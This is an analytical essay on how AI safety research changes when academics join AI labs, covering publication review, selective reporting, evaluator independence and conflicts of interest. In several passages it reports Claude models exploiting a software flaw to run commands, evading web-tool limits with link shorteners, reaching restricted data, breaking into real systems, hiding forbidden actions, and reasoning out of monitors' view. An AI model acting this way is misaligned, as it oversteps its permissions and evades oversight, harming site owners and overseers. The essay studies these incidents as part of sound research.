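The labs have also given universities new subjects, such as model organisms, which Anthropic's researchers pioneered. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability might suit universities particularly well, because researchers can improve its methods without the largest models and publish the results with little risk. Méloux and colleagues would have had less to test without the labs' work on sparse autoencoders.

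Researchers at the labs also take up questions raised elsewhere. The OpenAI work by Dupre la Tour and Mossing builds on a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues, a team based mostly outside the frontier labs. Betley's team trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. OpenAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause.

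Research agendas may also change because the models have changed. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text could miss more of that reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions that their developers had forbidden. Anthropic's *Alignment* lists investigations of such incidents among the alignment team's recent work. A university team with the same models and incidents might well have chosen the same questions, so the employer may matter less than it seems.

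Beliefs about AI risk could also explain some of the pattern. Strauss and colleagues attribute the focus on models, rather than products in use, partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic events. They think this philosophy spread through the companies and eventually reached universities through centres such as Berkeley's. If so, a researcher might work on the same questions at either Berkeley or Anthropic.

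Data on conference papers fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences for *Whose Safety?* and found that safety papers had come to outnumber ethics papers by 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because each paper could go into only one category and Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. The published results also don't separate company authors from university authors.

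### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations predict different things about who changes subject and when.

| Possible cause | What a study should find |
|---|---|
| Working at a lab | Movers change subject after they arrive, while similar people who stayed at universities don't |
| The labs' influence on universities | Groups with ties to a lab change subject sooner than groups without them |
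| New behaviour in the models | Groups with and without ties change at about the same time, soon after the behaviour becomes public |
| Beliefs about AI risk | People change subject before they move, and many who never move change too |

To isolate the effect of working at a lab, a study could compare movers with people who had published on similar subjects but stayed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that harms in use fell from 20% to 5% of the movers' papers and from 18% to 12% of the stayers'. The estimated effect would be

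$$(5 - 20) - (12 - 18) = -9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The other 6 points of the movers' decline would come from something that affected both groups. The comparison would still be misleading if the movers had already been planning to change subject, so the study would need several years of papers from before each move. The comparison would also miss any influence the labs had on the stayers, because their influence would look like part of the general trend.

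Researchers could use Anthropic's change of priorities to look for that influence. They could compare the projects that new students start in 2027 and 2028 at university interpretability groups with ties to Anthropic, through former students, mentors or funding, and at groups without such ties. If only the groups with ties turned to short-term safety work, those ties would be a likely reason. If both kinds of group did, Lindsey's arguments might have persuaded people, or they might have noticed the same changes in the models. Interviewing students before they chose a project could help to distinguish these explanations, particularly if the students said which jobs they hoped to get.

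Such a study would need finer categories than the existing ones. Delaney et al. and Strauss et al. each use a single category for interpretability. If Anthropic's team switched from explaining whole networks to building monitors but published the same number of papers, most of those papers could stay in that category, and neither count would show the change.

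## How the move changes what gets published

Researchers who leave a university for a company publish far less, so counting papers misses some of what a field is working on. Economists have measured this drop for AI researchers in general, but nobody seems to have measured it for safety researchers.

### Output after a move

Three years after moving permanently to industry, AI researchers in the United States were writing 65% fewer papers a year and receiving 530% more patents, compared with similar academics who changed universities, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Their work on pay used the same comparison and covered the same moves, made from 2004 to 2018. Any new job interrupts research for a while, so a comparison with people who stayed put might have exaggerated the effect.

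The drop in papers grew from 25% in the year of the move to 49% a year later and 59% the year after that, probably because work begun at the university kept coming out. The three-year figure comes from a regression coefficient of −1.04:

$$e^{-1.04} - 1 \approx -0.65$$

Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers' chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points after they moved. They describe this as a fall of a third, but 65% of the movers had published in a typical year beforehand, so it is nearly a half.

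The 530% increase in patents is from a very low base. Before they left, the movers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. From those averages, the estimates imply about 1.35 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year, or roughly four papers lost for each extra patent. The patent estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 120% to 1,700%, compared with 57% to 71% for the fall in papers.

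Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop in papers using different data.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who moved | AI researchers who left US universities for any other kind of employer | Computer scientists worldwide who joined one of six large technology firms |
| Comparison group | Academics who changed universities | Researchers who started tenure-track jobs |
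| Time after the move | Three years | Five years |
| Fall in all papers | 65% | 57% |
| Fall in AI papers | Not given separately | 46% |
| Fall in other papers | Not given separately | 65% |

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 more AI papers a year would have come out if these people had taken academic jobs instead. They caution that the people who joined the firms had been publishing more and more beforehand, perhaps because they hoped to be hired, and might not have kept up that pace at a university. Outside AI, security and robotics were among the subjects where publications fell most. Both include work on whether systems are safe to use, so they are closer to AI safety than most of the research in the data.

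A safety researcher's output might not fall by the same amount. Many of the movers in the payroll data presumably took jobs building products, while labs hire interpretability staff to do research. The last moves in the data were in 2018, before Anthropic existed. The study also included only people with about four years at universities before the move and four in industry after it, which leaves out professors who take two years' leave and then return.

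It also counts papers in an academic database, which may miss long articles on a company's research site. A safety researcher who switched from conference papers to such articles would then seem to publish less, even if they published just as much. But some labs have reportedly become stricter about publication since 2018, which could make the real drop larger.

The fall in papers has several possible causes. A researcher may have been too busy with a product to write anything, may have written a report that only colleagues can read, or may have written a paper that the company refused to release. These causes don't matter equally, because only in the last case has the company stopped the public from reading a finished paper. The payroll data don't show which of the three occurred.

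### Novelty and impact

The quality of the papers that movers still publish is harder to judge. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports a decline in novelty and impact, while its forerunner, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found only some sign that movers' academic impact stagnated. But Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the large firms became more likely to produce AI papers in the top tenth for citations, though about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any cited work at all.

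These results could be consistent if companies release fewer papers but still publish their biggest successes. A researcher who used to publish three moderately cited papers a year might then publish one highly cited paper in three years. The studies also use different data and cover different groups of employers, so the disagreement may not have a single explanation. Citations are a poor measure of novelty, because nearly everyone who uses a popular tool cites the paper that introduced it.

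### Who decides what a lab publishes

Publication review is a company's internal process for deciding what its researchers may publish, and when. University professors can usually post a paper online as soon as they finish it. At an AI company, other people have to agree first, and they may object because the paper describes a training method that a competitor could copy, makes the company look bad, or explains how to get round a safeguard. In the last case, a delay protects the public as well as the company. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applied, because a paper on how to break a model's safeguards, for example, is both dangerous and embarrassing to the company.

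Google DeepMind's publication rules are the best known because seven current and former scientists there described them to the Financial Times in spring 2025, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and certain papers had to wait six months, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company withheld some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. It also withheld research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, perhaps to avoid provoking OpenAI into publishing similar research on Google's models. All four articles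 summarise the same Financial Times report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The scientists were talking about AI research in general, and the rules seem to be aimed mostly at work that competitors could use. But research on a model's weaknesses is often safety research. A six-month wait might do more harm in this area than in others, because the company may have replaced the model by the time a paper about its flaw comes out.

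The best-documented dispute at OpenAI is over economic research. In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four sources, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects, such as job losses. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope (CleanTechnica, *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue*, 2025). At least two employees reportedly left over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

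Saunders discusses in *AI Politics 13* a rule attributed to OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company shouldn't release problems without solutions. Under such a rule, OpenAI couldn't publish a finding that AI was about to eliminate many jobs until it had a remedy to recommend. Applied to safety research, the rule would delay findings that nobody yet knows how to act on, which may be the ones other researchers most need to see.

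There is no clear evidence that OpenAI treats safety research this way. But Miles Brundage, whose work was closer to safety, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he considered important, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

No comparable group of insiders seems to have described Anthropic's rules, but the company gives some of its reasons for leaving things out in its publications. For example, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) doesn't name the organisations whose websites Claude models had misused, and it gives fewer details than it otherwise would have. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and that they had asked not to be named. Separately, companies can redact the evidence that outside evaluators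 rely on.

### From conference papers to company reports

Much of what labs now tell the public about safety never goes to a conference or journal. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. By October 2026 it was also publishing more frequent reports on how its models behave.

Samuel Bowman, the New York University professor on leave at Anthropic, was first author of an early risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025). He and his colleagues considered whether the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

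In the full report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its own models posed no significant risk of what it called sabotage. The report didn't cover other problems, such as flattery or models writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Academics also choose their questions and argue for their conclusions, but they don't usually work for the company that would have to withdraw a product if they were wrong.

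Conference organisers choose a paper's referees and can reject the paper. Anthropic arranged for two of its own researchers and METR to review the sabotage report, and it published both reviews. Given METR's expertise, its review may well have been more thorough than a conference referee's, but Anthropic decided whether to have an outside review at all.

A company can also correct its reports quickly. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later it clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system, and it listed the change at the front of the report. A referee might have caught this before publication, but peer review takes months, and a risk report that came out months after the model would be much less useful.

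Companies also decide how long their reports are and when to publish them. Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model as a public preview. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the card had no substantive detail about outside testing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson defended the company.

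Nobody seems to have measured whether university safety groups are copying the labs' formats, such as system cards, risk reports and blog posts. A group that doesn't release models has no launch to write a system card for, and its doctoral students still need conference papers. People outside the labs were posting safety research on LessWrong before the labs had risk reports, so a university group that blogs its results isn't necessarily imitating Anthropic.

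In June 2026, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was encouraging academics to focus on openly available research in response to frontier AI companies publishing less.

### What companies still send to conferences

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The papers cover AI in general, not just safety. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. The number of such papers may not have fallen, though, because the conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

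They also checked whether each paper that reported experiments gave seven kinds of information needed to repeat them, including the code, data and hardware. Papers with industry authors gave less of this information than purely academic papers until 2017, and have given more since 2018. Over the whole period, industry papers did better in 200 of 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie, a difference that could easily be chance. But that total combines the years when academic papers did better with the years when industry papers did, so it is a poor test of whether the order changed.

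Coakley and colleagues suggest that the research companies still submit may be essentially academic, done by people who trained at universities and kept their habits. The code may also no longer give the company an advantage. If so, publication review could explain both trends. A company that keeps its most valuable work to itself will send conferences the papers it can document fully without losing an advantage, so better documentation could accompany more secrecy.

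The language model checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to its code, not whether the link worked or the code was complete. The data also end in 2024, before the Financial Times reported on Google DeepMind's stricter rules.

Papers of all kinds have become more open. The share that provided code and used open data rose from 11% to 64% over the decade. From this, Coakley and colleagues estimate that other researchers could reproduce 64% of the experimental papers from 2024, up from 28% in 2014. These estimates are very uncertain because they rely on success rates from an earlier attempt to reproduce 22 papers.

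### When only the good results appear

Good documentation can't correct for results that never come out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks really fails 20% of the time. A lab runs ten tests of 50 attempts each. Some go better than others by luck, and the failure rates are 10%, 14%, 16%, 18%, 18%, 22%, 22%, 24%, 26% and 30%. They average 20%, as they should. If the lab releases only the results below 20%, the public sees five tests with an average of

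$$\frac{10 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 18}{5} = 15.2\%.$$

Nobody has faked anything, so each of the five papers could include its code and data, and anyone who reanalysed them would get the same numbers. An outsider who ran a new test of 50 attempts could easily get a result near 15% by chance, so one replication probably wouldn't expose the problem.

If the tests differ only by luck, larger ones shrink the error. With $n$ attempts in each test, the published average will be too low by roughly

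$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{n}}.$$

This is about 4.5 percentage points for 50 attempts and less than half a point for 5,000. But test results often differ for real reasons. If a safeguard works well in English and badly in other languages, and the lab publishes only the English results, running more attempts won't correct the public's impression of the safeguard.

Academics also leave results unpublished, though often different ones. A paper showing that a famous company's safeguard fails is more exciting than one showing that it works. If university researchers had run the same ten tests and published only the results above 20%, their average would have been 24.8%. A reader who saw equal numbers of lab and university papers would get the right average, but if labs produced 80% of the papers, the overall average would be about 17%. Researchers moving from universities to labs could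 therefore make a safeguard look better even if neither kind of employer changed its publishing habits.

The example is much simpler than real publication review. The closest reported practice is at Google DeepMind, where former researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by its own models, according to Sherwood News. It is unclear how often this happened or whether any of that work was about safety.

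### Failures that labs report themselves

Labs probably publish safety research more freely than other research. A method for detecting when a model is lying gives competitors less of an advantage than a method for training a better model, and a company that fears an accident at another lab has a reason to share the detection method. Safety papers can also improve a company's reputation.

AI companies also sometimes publish bad news about their own models. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action that Claude took during tests and the company's own use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool.

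Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified them, briefed the White House and said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It also stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

A company that released only flattering results would be unlikely to have published this report. But Anthropic had already told the agencies, so it may have expected the news to come out anyway. The report is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will disclose failures involving outsiders than that it will disclose failures nobody else could discover.

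An earlier disclosure shows how a lab can get its own record wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. The company had found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. To disclose the incidents quickly, it had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed some transcripts.

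Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's staff discovered the missing set in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. They then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. They found no other case as serious.

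This search was far more thorough than most outsiders could have carried out. Its main weakness is that Claude was looking for misbehaviour by Claude models, so it might have missed anything it didn't recognise as misbehaviour. The fourth incident also suggests that preparing for outside review can improve a company's account, because Anthropic found its mistake while preparing material for METR. In another case the public didn't have to rely on Anthropic, because the UK AI Security Institute published its own report of an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

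### What outsiders can't find out

Outsiders have no list of the research a lab decided not to publish. They generally don't know how many safety studies the lab has run, how many papers its researchers have submitted for internal review, or how many the reviewers have rejected. Even a full list of rejected papers would leave out the studies that researchers never started because they expected a rejection.

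A paper may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as an experiment that failed for technical reasons or a researcher who moved to a more urgent project. Former employees can sometimes explain what happened, but those with a complaint are more likely to talk to reporters than those who were happy with the process, and some may have signed confidentiality agreements.

Saunders compares OpenAI's selective publication with that of drug companies, which for decades didn't publish failed clinical trials. Reforms that followed the scandal over Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, now require them to register many trials publicly, so other people can at least notice when results are missing.

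AI labs don't seem to have a similar register for safety tests. One would be useful even if labs kept some of the results secret. In the invented example, if readers knew that the lab had run ten tests and released every result below 20%, they would know that the five missing results were 20% or higher. They could then work out that the average for all ten was at least 17.6%, which is still below the true rate but closer than the published 15.2%.

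## What makes safety research independent

A register of safety tests would show readers that some results were missing, but they would still have to decide how far to trust the rest. That depends partly on how much control the company had over the people who produced them. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Who pays the researcher?
2. Who chooses the question?
3. Who grants access to the model?
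4. Who can stop publication?
5. Where does the researcher hope to work next?

A study of a company's model is fully independent only if the company neither funds the work nor controls access to the model. Almost no research on unreleased models can meet this standard, because only the company can grant access to them. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends more on the study than on the researcher. A professor with a Google grant has a conflict of interest when testing Gemini but much less of one when testing Claude.

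Control over publication probably does the most damage, because readers can dispute a biased paper but not an unpublished one. The harm from control over access is less obvious. A company can refuse testers access next time, and if it runs the model on its own computers, it can usually read what they type and could learn which weakness they are looking for before they publish anything. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to fully trust evaluators' independence or results unless they have privacy.

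### Outsiders, academics and correct results

A researcher can work outside a company without being independent of it. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first outside evaluator to work inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet.

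Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, though the managers who run its evaluation business might disagree.

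A university post doesn't guarantee independence. Samuel Bowman was still on leave from New York University when he co-wrote Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. Readers could infer something about his training from his university affiliation, but they couldn't tell from it who had the power to block the report's publication.

A study's independence doesn't determine whether its findings are correct. Anthropic's own staff, for example, searched records that outsiders couldn't and found the fourth case of a Claude model breaking into real systems. Independence matters most when readers can't check a result. If a lab publishes an experiment on an open-weight model with all its code and data, a sceptic can rerun it, so who funded the work matters less.

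### Hard cases

The table applies the five questions to people and projects that are hard to classify. It shows typical arrangements, and individual contracts vary.

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who grants model access | Who can stop publication | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor on leave at a lab who still supervises students | The lab pays the professor; the university or a grant pays the students | The lab, for the professor's own work; professor and student, for a thesis | The lab, for the professor; students mostly use open-weight models | The lab, for the professor's own work; normally nobody, for a thesis | The lab or the old post; students may hope to follow |
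| Doctoral student on a lab fellowship | The lab | The student and a lab mentor | The lab | Usually the lab | Often the same lab |
| University paper with a lab co-author | Each author's employer | The authors together | Often the lab | The lab, if its employee needs approval | Students may want to join the co-author |
| Non-profit evaluator that depends on a lab for access | Donors or the lab | The evaluator, within what the lab will show | The lab | The lab, for confidential details | Another evaluator, a government or a lab |
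| Former employee who holds lab shares | A new employer, plus any gain on the shares | The researcher | Nobody special; the same access as the public | The lab, if an exit agreement allows it | Anywhere, perhaps another lab |
| University group whose donor has ties to a lab | The donor | The group, within what the donor supports | The same as for other outsiders | Normally nobody | Anywhere, though the group may need another grant |

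The doctoral student on a fellowship is the least independent of the six, because the lab is at least part of the answer to every question. The student becomes more independent after returning to the university, but may still want a job at the lab.

Independence is harder to judge when a professor on leave at an AI company still supervises students. Their projects look independent, but the professor who reads their drafts works for the company and may own its shares. The professor might suggest dropping an unfavorable result about the company's model without meaning any harm. A department could easily reduce this problem by appointing a second supervisor for any thesis that tests the professor's employer.

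When an AI lab's employee co-authors a paper with academics, the employee's contract can restrict all of them. If the lab refuses permission to publish, the academics could remove the employee's name and publish anyway, but probably without the lab's data.

Owning shares in an AI company creates a conflict of interest that is easy to calculate. If a former employee holds $2 million of shares and publishes a finding that lowers the company's value by 2%, they lose $40,000. Very few safety findings would move a share price that much, so for most papers the direct cost is close to zero. The conflict is more serious for a current employee who has to decide whether a major model is safe to release.

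METR is the best-known non-profit that depends on labs for access. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from frontier labs for evaluations, although they gave it free use of their models. METR also refuses donations from the labs' employees or at their direction.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They therefore depend on the company operationally, at least for this work, and it's hard to see how anyone could study unreleased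 models from the inside without doing so.

### The comparison with tobacco

The argument that company money biases academic work on AI is older than the recent moves of safety researchers to AI companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared large technology companies' support for research with the tobacco industry's. It covered AI ethics and computer science in general, not AI safety specifically.

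In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was reaching the public, American tobacco companies ran a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health researchers. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million, which led to nearly 2,600 papers.

Much of the research the tobacco industry funded was good science, and the bias came from the choice of projects. The people who controlled the funding, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health, and some went to studying other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The industry still benefited from the unrelated work. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the industry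 had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had received one. If past jobs and funding during their training also count, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie to these companies.

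These percentages leave out everyone whose website gave too little information, including 16 more ethics researchers. The 58% would fall to 39% if none of the 16 had received company grants, and rise to 71% if all of them had. Among professors who worked on any kind of AI, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received company money, so these figures give no sign that companies were aiming their grants at ethics research in particular.

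A bigger limitation is that the study measured who had received money but not how the money affected their work. It didn't compare the papers of funded and unfunded professors. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, and they point out that the tobacco industry's motives became known only through lawsuits. They think funding can affect research even when companies don't intend it to, because professors adjust their proposals to suit whoever is likely to pay.

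Frontier labs are only partly comparable to tobacco companies that funded academic research. A lab has much more control over a researcher it employs than a company has over a professor it gives a grant. But a tobacco company would hardly have let its head of research announce that its products might kill everyone, which is roughly what Evan Hubinger did at Anthropic. Still, a warning about future models may hurt a company less than proof that its current product is harming customers, so how a lab treats that kind of proof would be a better test of its tolerance for unwelcome findings.

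### The dispute over economists

In summer 2026 a similar argument started over the three economists Google and Anthropic had recruited. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that Exxon wouldn't let its employees write whatever they wanted about climate change, and that AI companies were no different. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. Carson didn't name the companies, so others can't check this. But he chairs a political group that Anthropic backs, which gives him some reason not to make the industry look bad.

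Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI and work, took a milder view. She expected the new recruits to press for the release of more data, but thought the public would lose something if the recruits couldn't speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have people's trust.

Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said that companies can narrow research just by being known to hire. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on that floor had some idea of working at Anthropic in the future. In May he had said publicly that he would never work for a big technology company, after a friend on Capitol Hill said that lawmakers preferred experts with industry ties.

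Casper's claim would be difficult to test. A professor can list a grant at the end of a paper, but a student who avoids a topic because of a job they might want later leaves no record and may not even be aware of the reason. The prospect of a job could also encourage critical research, since a lab may want to hire the person who found the flaw in its model.

The three economists had published work on the potential benefits of advanced AI before they moved. Optimistic papers from them now wouldn't show that their employers had changed their minds, though the companies may have chosen them partly for their views. One of them, Chad Jones, also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July. Anthropic said he was serving as an independent expert, which can mean that he doesn't speak for the company, but not that he is financially independent of it.

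### Insiders' knowledge, disclosure and other people's interests

The companies reply that their employees can learn things outsiders can't. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). He didn't know whether this was possible, but an outside economist couldn't try it. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, has said that its research improves the world's data even when the results reflect badly on AI.

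Data from inside an AI company can also be less useful than it sounds. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share figures on how people use ChatGPT. But she had to explain to policymakers that they couldn't learn from chatbot conversations whether an AI agent was about to replace an outsourced worker.

Another reply is that readers can allow for a conflict of interest if they know about it. Abdalla and Abdalla think this isn't enough, because disclosure only reveals that a problem exists. They would prefer to end or severely limit the financial relationships. But they accept that researchers can hardly do critical work without access to the companies' systems, and suggest laws that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics that access.

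Some evaluators try to manage conflicts of interest with rules. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, charges companies a market rate. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), rules out payment that depends on the result and additional grants from companies it evaluates. The policy also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. These rules remove the most direct incentives to favor a client, but a client who dislikes a report can still hire another evaluator next time.

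Disclosure can also cover limits on publication. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo and three other organisations assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

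METR had a similar right at Anthropic. It told readers of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, writing in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator can therefore contradict a company it depends on for access, at least on some points.

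Defenders of company research also point out that everyone else has interests too. Safety research outside the labs relies heavily on the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Gyges (2026) reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

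Gyges argues that these ties also reach METR. The foundation funded the organisation METR grew out of, recommending $1,515,000 in 2022, according to a comment under *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible*. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that the foundation had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but acknowledges having no proof. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

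None of this shows that the foundation has softened any result. A donor trying to reduce the risks of AI may want harsh assessments of every lab, including one they have invested in. But a university group that takes the foundation's money to test Anthropic's models should probably disclose the connection, just as it would disclose a grant from the company.

Governments don't have shares in AI companies, and the UK's AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. But ministers still influence which risks the institute tests. When the British government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. A government that hopes to attract investment from AI companies may also be reluctant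 to embarrass them. An academic who studies bias may have more freedom at a university, even with a company grant, than at a government institute that takes no company money.

### What researchers think of company research

Few studies have asked safety researchers whether they trust work from the labs. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., August 2026) touches on the question. The study surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, mostly to find out why the field does so little research with human participants. Fourteen of the interviewees were academics, two worked for non-profits and one worked in industry.

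Five of the 17 participants, including the only industry researcher, raised concerns about companies' influence or the quality and neutrality of their research. One of them, a manager at a European non-profit, said that companies have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and that it was a problem when people assumed the companies must be right because they have the best scientists. Another participant thought companies doing risky research should behave more like academics. But a doctoral student saw prejudice against universities among people in AI safety, who believed that much of the good research hadn't come from traditional universities.

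Five of the 17 interviewees expressed distrust of the labs, but that share can't be used to estimate how common distrust is among researchers. The interviews were open-ended, so the other 12 may have had the same doubts without mentioning them. The interviewees were also volunteers, and the survey didn't ask about trust in companies. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they included too few industry researchers to reflect the sector's influence.

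The interviews are better evidence that universities also limit people's choice of questions, even when no AI company is involved. One student's supervisor cared mainly about improving benchmark scores and reaching human-level AI, so the student planned to include the topics they thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A researcher had fully planned a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a major grant.

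### What people can say after they leave

Contracts can limit what former employees say about an AI company. A confidentiality agreement protects particular information, such as how the company trains its models. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism that reveals no secrets.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from mentioning that it existed. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at the company, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

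Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to take shares back. The company dropped the non-disparagement clause and released most former employees from it. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements that summer. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, asking companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and let staff raise risks publicly if internal channels failed.

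The episode makes it harder to interpret what former OpenAI employees said before 2024. Someone who left quietly may have been content, or may have had several hundred thousand dollars at stake. Because the agreement was secret, readers at the time could not take it into account.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

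SB 53's protection for employees who report risks covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an interpretability researcher or a visiting student whom the lab doesn't employ. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but the law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A researcher who reported that a chatbot was making lonely teenagers more isolated would probably not be protected, and SB 53 wouldn't require the company to publish the finding.

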